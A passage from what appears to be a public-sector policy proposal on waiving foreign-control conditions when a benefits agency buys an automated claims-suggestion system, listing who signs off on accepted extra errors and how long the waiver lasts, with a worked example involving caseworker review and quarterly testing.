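3. The team converts the difference into wrong suggestions per 100,000 claims. If it wants to set aside a sovereignty condition, it also describes which records or services a foreign order could reach.
4. The team lists the safeguards that will reduce the harm, and who will pay for them.
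5. The head of the agency accepts the loss by name. If it exceeds 500 wrong suggestions per 100,000 claims, the minister responsible for benefits signs instead. The purchasing team and the industry ministry can advise but can't sign.
6. The waiver ends after 12 months at the latest. A renewal needs a new search for suppliers, a new test and a new signature.
7. The agency publishes the record, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

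Suppose the government excludes Bidder A because of foreign control, and the agency buys Bidder C's system instead. The record would include an estimate that C will make about 1,000 more wrong suggestions per 100,000 claims than A, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,900. The minister accepts these extra errors for one year, on condition that a caseworker reads the whole file before refusing any claim. If C makes 66 or more mistakes on 1,000 claims in a quarterly test, the acceptance lapses, and caseworkers decide claims without C's suggestions until a version of the system passes the test.
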